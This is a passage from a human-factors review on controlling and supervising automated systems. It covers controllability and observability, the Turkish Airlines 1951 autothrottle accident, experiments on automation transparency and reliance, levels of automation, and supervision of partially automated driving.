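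Cowan and colleagues therefore think it more useful to ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable. Engineers can calculate how much effort it takes to reach each state, and they treat states that require too much as out of reach. Holding a system in a state is harder than passing through it. A controller holding twenty voltages at chosen values needs at least twenty independent inputs, even if one input could in principle bring the network to any state for an instant.

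Visibility also comes in degrees. A single sensor can in theory reveal the state of a whole network, but some states may barely affect its readings. A controller that depends on such weak signals has a very small stability margin, so a slight disturbance or a small modeling error can make it unstable. Often the only solution is to add sensors or inputs.

### What the equations leave out

Kalman's observability test determines whether a system's state can be worked out from its readings, but it doesn't account for the effort required. A computer can infer a heater's power from the slope of a temperature curve many times a second, and a person watching forty curves cannot, but the test gives the same result for both.

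The matrices also stay fixed in these examples, whereas a software update can suddenly change how a sub-system reacts without changing anything that neighbouring sub-systems can observe. Learned behaviour is even harder to represent, because nobody wrote equations for a controller trained on data, as an engineer can for a voltage regulator. Tests can yield an approximate A for the conditions they covered, but it may be wrong under other conditions.

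Ownership affects all three matrices. A company may not know how its neighbour's equipment responds, may not receive readings from it, and may have no right to command it. Structural controllability helps when the strength of a connection is unknown, but it requires a correct map of the connections. Spain's grid operator lacked such a map for many rooftop panels.

### Enough different responses

A controller also needs enough different responses. The law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, puts a limit on how well any regulator can do. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, from the Principia Cybernetica Web, states it as

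V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of distinct possibilities, measured on a logarithmic scale. D is the set of disturbances, R is the set of the regulator's responses, and E is the set of outcomes that remain. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes.

With six disturbances, two responses and no buffering, at least three different outcomes remain (6/2 = 3). If only one outcome is acceptable, at least two are unwanted. Giving the regulator six responses would help only if it could tell the six disturbances apart. If its sensor sorts them into two groups of three, it can do no better than before. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* also interprets the law this way, stating that the available information limits how much appropriate selection is possible.

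Buffering makes the law of requisite variety less strict than it sounds. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. Spare altitude is a similar buffer for a pilot, because it makes many different errors harmless for a while. Counting the possibilities in a real network is rarely feasible, so the law is more useful for identifying an inadequate controller than for specifying a good one.

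### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers of robots and software agents use looser requirements that also cover people. *How to make automated systems team players* gives two. Users should be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and they should be able to direct it. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) make knowing what the agent will do next a separate requirement, for a total of three.

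Observability here means that an actor lets others see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. The others must also be able to interpret the signals, a requirement that Kalman's test doesn't include. Predictability means that others can rely on an actor's behaviour when they plan their own. Directability means that an actor can direct others and be directed by them, through anything from an order to a hint. All three apply in both directions, so the machine should also be able to observe and predict the person.

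Delegating a task can create new needs of this kind. A blind person with a guide dog no longer has to see the way, but now has to control where the dog leads. To find such needs, Johnson and colleagues list the abilities that each task requires and rate who could perform it, who could assist, and how reliably. The designer then provides as much observability, predictability and directability as those relationships require. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Their method has no equivalent of a rank test, so designers have to rely on judgement and trial to decide whether they have provided enough.

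### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The most detailed account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one marked its own reading as unusable. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. This was physically impossible but within the instrument's design range, so the altimeter transmitted it as valid.

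Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which reduces engine thrust to idle. The mode requires a radio height below 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, and a few other settings. When the crew began to descend from 2,000 feet, the false height satisfied the last of these conditions. The thrust levers moved to idle and the pilots' displays showed RETARD. The right autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter, kept following the path to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift.

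The display showed the mode but not its cause, and it did not fully identify the mode. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, explains that the 737 has two modes labelled RETARD. One is used in an ordinary descent and normally gives way to a mode that protects the aircraft's speed. The other, retard flare, was active here and has no such protection. In retard flare, the autothrottle also pulls the levers back if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go.

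Dekker estimates that the automation behaved as the pilots expected for 70 seconds. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway without instructing it to descend, so it was about 170 feet above the normal path and had to lose height and speed together. The pilots therefore wanted idle thrust. The mode label should have been MCP SPD, the mode that holds a selected speed, but Dekker doubts that a first officer on his 17th flight in the type would have thought of this. After those 70 seconds, the warning signs were that the aircraft did not stop slowing down and the mode did not change. People are poor at noticing such non-events, especially when they have no reason to expect them.

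The crew knew the altimeter was faulty. The captain's display had shown −8 feet, false landing gear warnings had sounded, and a third pilot in the cockpit remarked on the failure during the approach. But they did not know how the altimeter affected the autothrottle, which their manuals did not explain. Dekker thinks they may have believed that flying on the right autopilot protected them. Showing them the faulty height more prominently would have helped little unless they also understood how it could affect the engines.

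Directability failed after predictability. The aircraft's speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, while the crew were doing the landing checklist. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn of an approaching stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. When a pilot set full thrust nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

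Boeing and maintenance staff had been able to see more of the problem. In 2004 a Boeing safety board reviewed two flights on which retard flare had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that pilots had enough warning to intervene and that this was not a safety problem. Its information was incomplete, though. Pilots had reported only a few of the 148 false heights recorded during 1,143 flights of the aircraft that later crashed. Maintenance staff could not find the cause because the altimeter's computer kept passing its self-test, as it did again after the crash.

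Better communication between the sub-systems could have helped without adding to the pilots' work. On some newer 737s, the software compares the two altimeter readings and blocks retard flare if they differ by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use that software, and the Dutch Safety Board found that the comparison did not always prevent the unwanted mode. The Board tested eight certified software versions and found that they did not all react to false heights in the same way, so pilots could fly aircraft that looked alike but responded differently.

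The investigators disagreed about how much to expect of the crew. The Board found that the pilots had failed to monitor speed and pitch, and that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. It also noted that every other crew known to have met similar altimeter problems had coped. Dekker objected that telling pilots to distrust the machine and watch it more closely still lets a single fault cause the same accident. The other crews' success shows that the cockpit gave enough information for a recovery in most cases. But Boeing estimated that altimeters gave false heights without a warning 456 times in 2008 alone, and with so many faults, relying on crews to recover in most cases is a weak safeguard.

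The Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning. Such a warning would not identify the altimeter as the cause, but with 24 seconds left, it was more useful for the pilots to know that their speed was low than to know why.

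## Do people control automation better when they can see more of it?

The display on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 showed what the autothrottle was doing, but not why or what it would do next. Chen and colleagues based a model of transparency on these three kinds of information in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, and many later experiments test some version of it.

### Three levels of transparency

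The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels. A Level 1 display shows the automation's goals and current actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind them, and Level 3 adds the outcomes the automation expects, often with an indication of their uncertainty. The levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and predicting, the three parts of situation awareness.

On flight 1951, the word RETARD was Level 1 information. A Level 2 display would have added that the left altimeter read −8 feet. A Level 3 display would have added that the thrust would stay at idle even when the aircraft became too slow.

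*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the SAT model. Researchers have to decide for themselves what belongs at each of the model's levels, and their choices have differed, so two "Level 3" displays may have little in common. Some engineers who work on remotely operated robots use "transparent" in the opposite sense, to describe equipment so unobtrusive that the operator forgets it is there.

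### How the experiments measure success

Many of the experiments give people an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong. A hit means accepting correct advice, and a correct rejection means overruling wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on hits and zero on correct rejections, so researchers need both rates. Signal detection theory combines them into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

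c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong. Bias, c, is negative when the person leans towards agreeing with the advice.

An operator who follows 85% of the good advice and 28% of the bad has a d′ of 1.62 and a c of −0.23. If the operator starts to follow 91% of the good advice but still follows 28% of the bad, d′ rises to 1.92 and c falls to −0.38. The operator is more accurate but catches no more of the adviser's mistakes.

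Researchers usually measure workload with ratings, such as the NASA Task Load Index, which has six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Some also measure pupil size or where people look. To measure situation awareness, they may freeze a simulation without warning and ask people what is happening and what will happen next, or they may ask people to rate their own awareness. In one experiment, the freeze method showed a benefit from transparency, but the self-rating did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the self-rating may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

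Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship with an automated adviser. Their reported trust in the adviser accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it (r = 0.45).

### Choosing a vehicle with imperfect advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports one of the clearest experiments on this question. In it, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles for each mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weights of these criteria varied between missions, and conditions such as rain along the route could change a vehicle's scores. An automated aid recommended a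 vehicle, and the participant had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it made mistakes.

With low transparency, the display showed how heavily the aid weighted each criterion. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, which conditions it had taken into account, and how much it had added or subtracted for them. This made the aid's errors visible because, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its chart if it had failed to account for rain. To stop participants from rejecting the advice whenever they noticed an error, the researchers also put harmless errors into some of the correct recommendations.

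Everyone did 100 missions at each level. For 67 of the participants, the aid also labelled its advice "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report these averages:

| | Low transparency | High transparency | Low, with confidence | High, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
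| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In 100 missions without confidence labels, participants therefore made about 82 correct choices with low transparency and between 86 and 87 with high transparency. Almost all of the gain came from participants accepting good advice more often. With high transparency, they still followed about seven of the 25 bad recommendations, although the display contained the information they needed to identify them. High transparency also raised their ratings of trust and usability.

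In 20 practice missions without the aid, participants had chosen correctly 82% to 84% of the time. The aid alone was right 75% of the time. With low transparency, participants using the aid did no better than they had without it, and high transparency added only about three or four percentage points. Even this may overstate the benefit, because participants did the unaided missions first, when they had the least practice.

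The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, although participants used them. When the aid was somewhat confident, they caught 74% of its errors, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of its good advice, 87% instead of 91%. Sensitivity hardly changed. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless the person can find the mistake, so the label was only a reason to check more carefully.

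An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had a better result with pilots deciding how to respond to ice on an aircraft. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could improve by disagreeing with it, and some said they did.

### When agreeing is a mistake

Leaning towards an adviser that is usually right makes sense. Signal detection theory gives the best amount of bias as

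c* = ln[R(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of advice that is correct and R is how many times worse it is to follow bad advice than to reject good advice. In the vehicle study, p was 0.75. If both errors are equally bad, someone with a d′ of 2.18 should have a bias of about −0.50. The participants' average with high transparency and no confidence labels was −0.40, so they actually agreed a little less readily than they should have.

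The answer changes when bad advice is dangerous, as when following it could destroy an aircraft but rejecting good advice might only waste some fuel. If following bad advice is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the best bias is about +0.55, which means the operator should lean against the aid. A display that makes people more inclined to agree would then be harmful unless it also made them much better at finding errors.

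### Extra information, recommendations and reminders

In the vehicle study, extra information always came with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Participants received no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and everyone worked both with and without recommendations.

Recommendations made people faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. Extra information sped up decisions and reduced workload, but it improved accuracy significantly only when people also had a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues found that people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation. Simply removing the recommendation is still a poor remedy, because people would make less accurate decisions overall despite the closer examination.

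*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports a test of a trust-feedback system in the same kind of task. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message advised them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages didn't improve accuracy with either low or high transparency, apparently because being careful isn't enough if people don't know where to look.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six vehicle experiments from their own research programme. On average, higher transparency increased hits and sensitivity, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It did not increase correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the automation. The six experiments used much the same task, so the pattern is better established for that task than for automation in general.

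In these experiments, transparency mainly reduced disuse, which means rejecting good advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people accepted 88% of good advice when given a medium amount of information and 94% when given a large amount. With the medium amount, they rejected more good advice from a less reliable aid than from a more reliable one, but this difference disappeared with the large amount. How often they rejected bad advice did not change significantly.

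Results from other tasks are less consistent. A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that transparency reduced correct rejections, while one of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found that it increased both hits and correct rejections. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), an explanation raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often people followed the aid. When the aid was wrong, they followed it about 71% of the time with or without the explanation.

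Pharmer and colleagues' ship experiment is more encouraging. Their adviser usually recommended turning right to pass behind another ship, as the collision regulations require, but it sometimes recommended turning left. In an earlier study, participants had followed only 48% of the left-turn recommendations. In this experiment, the adviser took the regulations into account and the instructions explained this beforehand, and participants followed 61% of them. They also followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, down from 85%.

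This suggests that people can use an explanation well if they learn it before the task and can apply it as a simple rule. But Pharmer and colleagues had changed the adviser's algorithm along with the instructions, and each participant saw only four wrong recommendations. In their second experiment, with 56 students, they added the adviser's confidence as a percentage, which made no significant difference to how often people followed good or bad advice.

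### Navigators and nuclear operators

Professionals know more about the equipment, and they often supervise a process instead of answering one question at a time. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret displays from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The displays showed 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and varied across four levels of transparency.

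Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic also no longer affected how well they understood the system's reasoning. But when the display showed that reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. A few extra seconds may be harmless when another vessel is miles away but unacceptable when a collision is close. The navigators' task was to interpret the displays, so the experiment doesn't show whether better understanding would have led to better steering.

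The 2022 review describes three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) ran with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, displays put information about what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, and some versions added spoken messages. This kind of transparency led operators to rate the work as less complex, respond faster to faults, detect abnormal conditions better and complete the required steps more successfully. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken messages explained what had failed and why.

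The third experiment used automation that ran the whole plant through a cold start. Operators had separate displays of the automation's past and current actions, in addition to the ordinary plant displays. The extra displays did not improve situation awareness, reduce workload or help operators reach their goals. Operators who had them detected fewer abnormal conditions and checked the plant less often, possibly because the displays drew their attention away from it.

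### Army aviators with four tasks

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A program estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate was too high, the program took over a task or suggested doing so. When the estimate was too low, the program returned a task or suggested that the aviator take it back.

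Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions, which paired two displays with two kinds of handover. The transparent display had a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching tasks. The opaque display had only the automation switches. With voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handovers, the program made the change and the aviator could not overrule it.

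Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload (p = .002) and lowered both comprehension and projection, which is the ability to foresee what comes next. They also conclude that voluntary handovers improved the calibration of trust. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. Their own averages support only part of this:

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
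|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze on fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

With the transparent display, aviators' comprehension fell, but their projection rose sharply. They also multitasked more efficiently and responded better to the warning lights. These were the only two workload measures that differed significantly between the displays, and both suggest that transparency lowered workload. Self-rated workload barely changed.

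The p-value of .002 comes from a composite of ten workload measures that the researchers built with principal component analysis. The choice of positive and negative direction in this method is arbitrary, so a real difference between the displays can be reported in the wrong direction, which may have happened here. If the averages are right, the study is poor evidence for hiding information from pilots, and the transparent display with voluntary handovers looks at least as good as the combination that Vogl and colleagues recommend.

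The transparent panel also let aviators adjust, to some extent, how the program made its decisions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more from the effect of controlling more.

### Voluntary and forced handovers

The evidence on handovers is easier to interpret. With voluntary handovers, which let the human decide when control changes hands, comprehension rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on the opaque display and from 0.57 to 0.82 on the transparent one. Scores on the radio task also rose significantly. The extra decisions did not measurably increase workload.

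Part of the gain in comprehension may just be better memory. One question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people are more likely to remember a switch they operated themselves. This is still useful, because an operator who remembers what the automation is responsible for has a better mental model of it.

The trust result is weaker than "improved calibration" suggests. Aviators gave similar trust ratings in every condition. The only individual trust measure that differed significantly was time spent watching the automated fuel task, which was lower after voluntary handovers (p = .049). Calibration means matching trust to reliability, but the automation was about equally reliable throughout, so the aviators may have trusted it more without judging its reliability any better.

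Vogl and colleagues would keep forced handovers for emergencies, with a display that clearly states the reason and a quick way for the pilot to take back control. Their experiment did not test this exception, but the argument for it is the same as for automatic braking before a collision.

### Why the syntheses disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and found a promising overall trend. In the nine that measured situation awareness, transparency either improved it or had no effect. Only two experiments found higher workload. The benefits were clearer when people judged the automation's proposals or supervised it than when they only monitored it.

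The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) was more favourable to transparency. As Pharmer and colleagues summarise it, transparency had a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and improved situation awareness. People also depended more on the automation. If automation is usually right, depending on it more will raise average accuracy even when people are no better at detecting its errors. The large accuracy benefit is therefore compatible with the agreement bias in the vehicle experiments.

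Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect. When a few studies have very different results, their average can be too uncertain to support a conclusion, even if transparency helped performance in some of them and harmed it in others.

The number of tasks probably explains some of the variation. In most of the vehicle experiments, participants had one decision to make and nothing else to watch. The same research group has also tested participants with a second task or less time. Transparency still helped, but it did not prevent these conditions from reducing accuracy. An overloaded operator may therefore make better decisions with a transparent display than without one, but still perform worse than someone who is less busy.

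The arrangement of the information seems to matter more than its quantity. The nuclear operators benefited when the automation's activity appeared beside the equipment they already had to watch, but not when it appeared on separate screens. Skraaning and Jamieson changed the scale of the automation as well as the layout, so layout alone may not explain the difference. The result fits another experiment in the review, in which more text on the display raised workload because people had more to read.

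Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Four used people the reviewers classed as experts, but in two of those four they were ordinary car drivers. Expertise still explains less than one might expect, since the navigators and the nuclear operators also benefited from some forms of transparency. Professionals may react differently to bad advice, however, because a pilot has training, colleagues and a much stronger reason to check it than a student who stands to lose part of a small bonus.

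### Showing less, or showing it later

One proposed solution is to show details only when the operator asks for them, since people might study information more carefully if they chose to see it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants opened the detailed display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

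Participants in the first experiment opened the details more often on missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never opened the details. Detail on demand works only if people know when they need it, and someone who has accepted a plausible but wrong recommendation has no particular reason to look further. The Turkish Airlines crew would have faced the same problem during the 70 seconds when the automation seemed to be doing what they wanted.

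Another option is to vary the display by phase of work, showing full explanations during training and quiet periods and only the essentials when the operator is busy. Vogl and colleagues recommend this for aviation. The navigators' slower understanding supports the idea better than the aviators' results do, but neither experiment tested a display that changed between phases. Such a display could cause trouble if it hid information an operator had learned to rely on.

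Alarms need similar restraint. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) describes central monitoring stations that show dozens of measurements for several patients at once. The clutter divides staff attention, background noise can mask important alarms, and a single emergency can leave nobody free to watch the other patients.

Networks make this worse because alarms that are rare for each sub-system add up. If 1,000 sub-systems each give one false alarm a day, the control room receives one every 86 seconds on average, which is slightly longer than the Spanish operators had to react to the rising voltage.

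Designers can filter alarms by raising thresholds, combining alarms with the same cause, or ranking them by urgency. Graded alarms have some experimental support. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people who were also doing another task performed better with alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" than with on-off alarms. The intermediate grade helped them judge which alarms deserved attention.

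However, a filter is itself an automated sub-system. Its worst error is suppressing a genuine alarm, which is hard to notice because the operator's screen looks the same as when nothing is wrong. Designers and investigators therefore need a record of every alarm the filter removed, even though showing that record to the operator would defeat the filter's purpose.

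## How does more autonomy change what a supervisor can see and do?

An alarm filter takes over part of the operator's work, and in doing so it also decides what the operator gets to see. The best-known scale of automation already mixes these two things. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT drew it up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and engineers usually quote it in this form:

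| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the human |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the human only if asked |
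| 9 | Carries it out and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

Each step up to step 7 gives the human slightly less control over the decision. From step 7 to step 9, the computer does the same work, and only the information that reaches the human changes. An engineer could move a system from step 9 back to step 7 by adding a message, without reducing the machine's authority.

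### Four stages of a task

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting), each of which could have its own level of automation.

Lecture slides from NASA apply this idea to a cockpit aid that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. When analysing traffic, the aid can display every nearby aircraft (a low level of automation) or only the most likely threat (a high level). When helping with the decision, it can offer possible manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left, or choose one and call out "climb, climb". Some versions also fly the manoeuvre.

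On the ten-step scale, offering a few manoeuvres is step 3 and recommending one is step 4. Flying the manoeuvre without the pilot's approval is step 6 or higher. Filtering the traffic display has no step, because the scale starts with the computer offering options for action. Filtering still affects what the pilot can do, because if the display shows only one aircraft, the pilot cannot object that the recommended climb leads towards another.

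### What a single number leaves out

Even with both dimensions, engineers cannot always rank two systems by how automated they are. One aid might show only the greatest threat and give no advice, while another shows all the traffic and suggests two manoeuvres. Neither ranks above the other, because automation at different stages has no common unit. Engineers can rank two systems only if one is at least as automated as the other at every stage.

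A level-of-automation number also doesn't show how people and machines depend on each other. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the autothrottle relied on a faulty altimeter, and the autopilot raised the nose to compensate for the lost thrust, but neither fact would have changed the autothrottle's number. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether these scales predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex workplaces.

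The scale also measures one task at a time, but automating a task can change the rest of the job. Følstad, Engen and colleagues interviewed people who worked on systems for air traffic, crisis management and crowd evacuation for *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*. In air traffic, several controllers handle a flight in turn, and a choice that looks good to the first can force poor choices on later ones. The researchers developing the air traffic system wanted software to settle the small scheduling decisions so that controllers could plan across several airports. Giving the machine more autonomy would then give people more influence over the network. This is only a hope, because the evidence came from four representatives of a project that was still developing its system.

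### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it automated a later stage, more stages, or the same stage at a higher level. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the result to felling trees, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Three of them had worked on the meta-analysis.

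The analysts ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then compared the two rankings. Without ties, the measure they used, Kendall's tau, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Three systems form three pairs. If the more automated system does better in two pairs and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The averages across experiments were:

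| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Main task by hand, after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |

These figures show how consistently a measure rises or falls, but not by how much. The benefit for routine work is clear. The fall in workload is less certain than later summaries suggest, because two of the 12 experiments found a strong rise and four found no effect. The average fall also misses the analysts' threshold for significance (t = −1.28; the threshold was −1.36). The result for situation awareness only just meets the threshold, and it partly reflects performance because the measure included errors such as following bad advice.

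The losses became marked when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the average τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a failure. The analysts attribute the losses to people no longer having to keep their understanding of the situation up to date when automation chooses for them.

The figure of −0.90 rests on very little data. Judging by the values for each experiment, only two of the six experiments tested manual work after a failure, and their τ values were −0.82 and −1.00. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible, but other laboratories need to test it before designers treat it as a firm rule.

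Even a strong lumberjack effect is not always a reason to automate less. If the automation fails on a share p of occasions, a higher degree is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · G > p · L,

where G is the extra benefit when it works and L is the extra harm when it fails. With one failure in 1,000 occasions, the extra harm can be almost 1,000 times the extra benefit before the two balance. Some harms are that large, which is why the same degree of automation can suit a warehouse but not a reactor.

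### A test with nuclear operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the effect among professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system without help and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. A relief valve failed to close while they worked.

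More automation did not significantly worsen the crews' response to the valve, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns people who lose their automated help or get wrong advice from it, whereas in this experiment the valve failed and the procedure system kept working. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking how important each plant reading was, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real loss. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

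Because of the first objection, the experiment cannot refute the lumberjack effect. But its result is still useful in practice, because operators more often face a broken plant with working automation than the reverse. In a network, the distinction between plant failure and automation failure can also disappear. The autothrottle on flight 1951 followed its rules after another sub-system gave it a false height, so whether the automation "failed" depends on which sub-systems the investigator counts as part of it.

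### Why supervisors lose track

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The supervisor must take over when conditions are unusually difficult, using skills that have faded because the machine normally does the work. Supervisors of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

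Bainbridge also saw two problems with monitoring. People cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a computer makes a decision because it does so better or faster than a person, the person has no sound basis for checking it in real time. The 2011 NeTWork workshop similarly claimed that monitoring highly reliable automation is in a sense impossible.

Suppose a controller is at fault in one of every 10,000 checks. An excellent supervisor notices 95% of the faults and wrongly suspects one in 1% of the other checks. In a million checks, the supervisor will correctly suspect a fault 95 times and wrongly suspect one about 10,000 times. Fewer than one suspicion in a hundred is correct, so a supervisor who acts on every suspicion will mostly interrupt a working controller, while one who learns from experience to ignore them will miss the faults. Trying harder to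 notice faults cannot solve this, because catching all 100 would barely change the proportion of suspicions that are correct.

Reducing false suspicions solves the problem. If an independent sensor wrongly reported a fault in only one of 100,000 checks, the same million checks would produce about ten false reports and 95 correct ones. The workshop's claim therefore holds for a person watching a reliable machine without help, but it is too strong as a general statement. Supervisors can respond well to a rare fault if another instrument detects it and they still have time to act.

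### Drivers as supervisors

Partially automated cars have turned many ordinary drivers into supervisors. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. It reports the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

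Drivers looked away from driving more when the automation was on, by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). They also did more side tasks, such as texting, by 0.28 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.51). The increase in side tasks came mainly from three groups tested in simulators, where the difference was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

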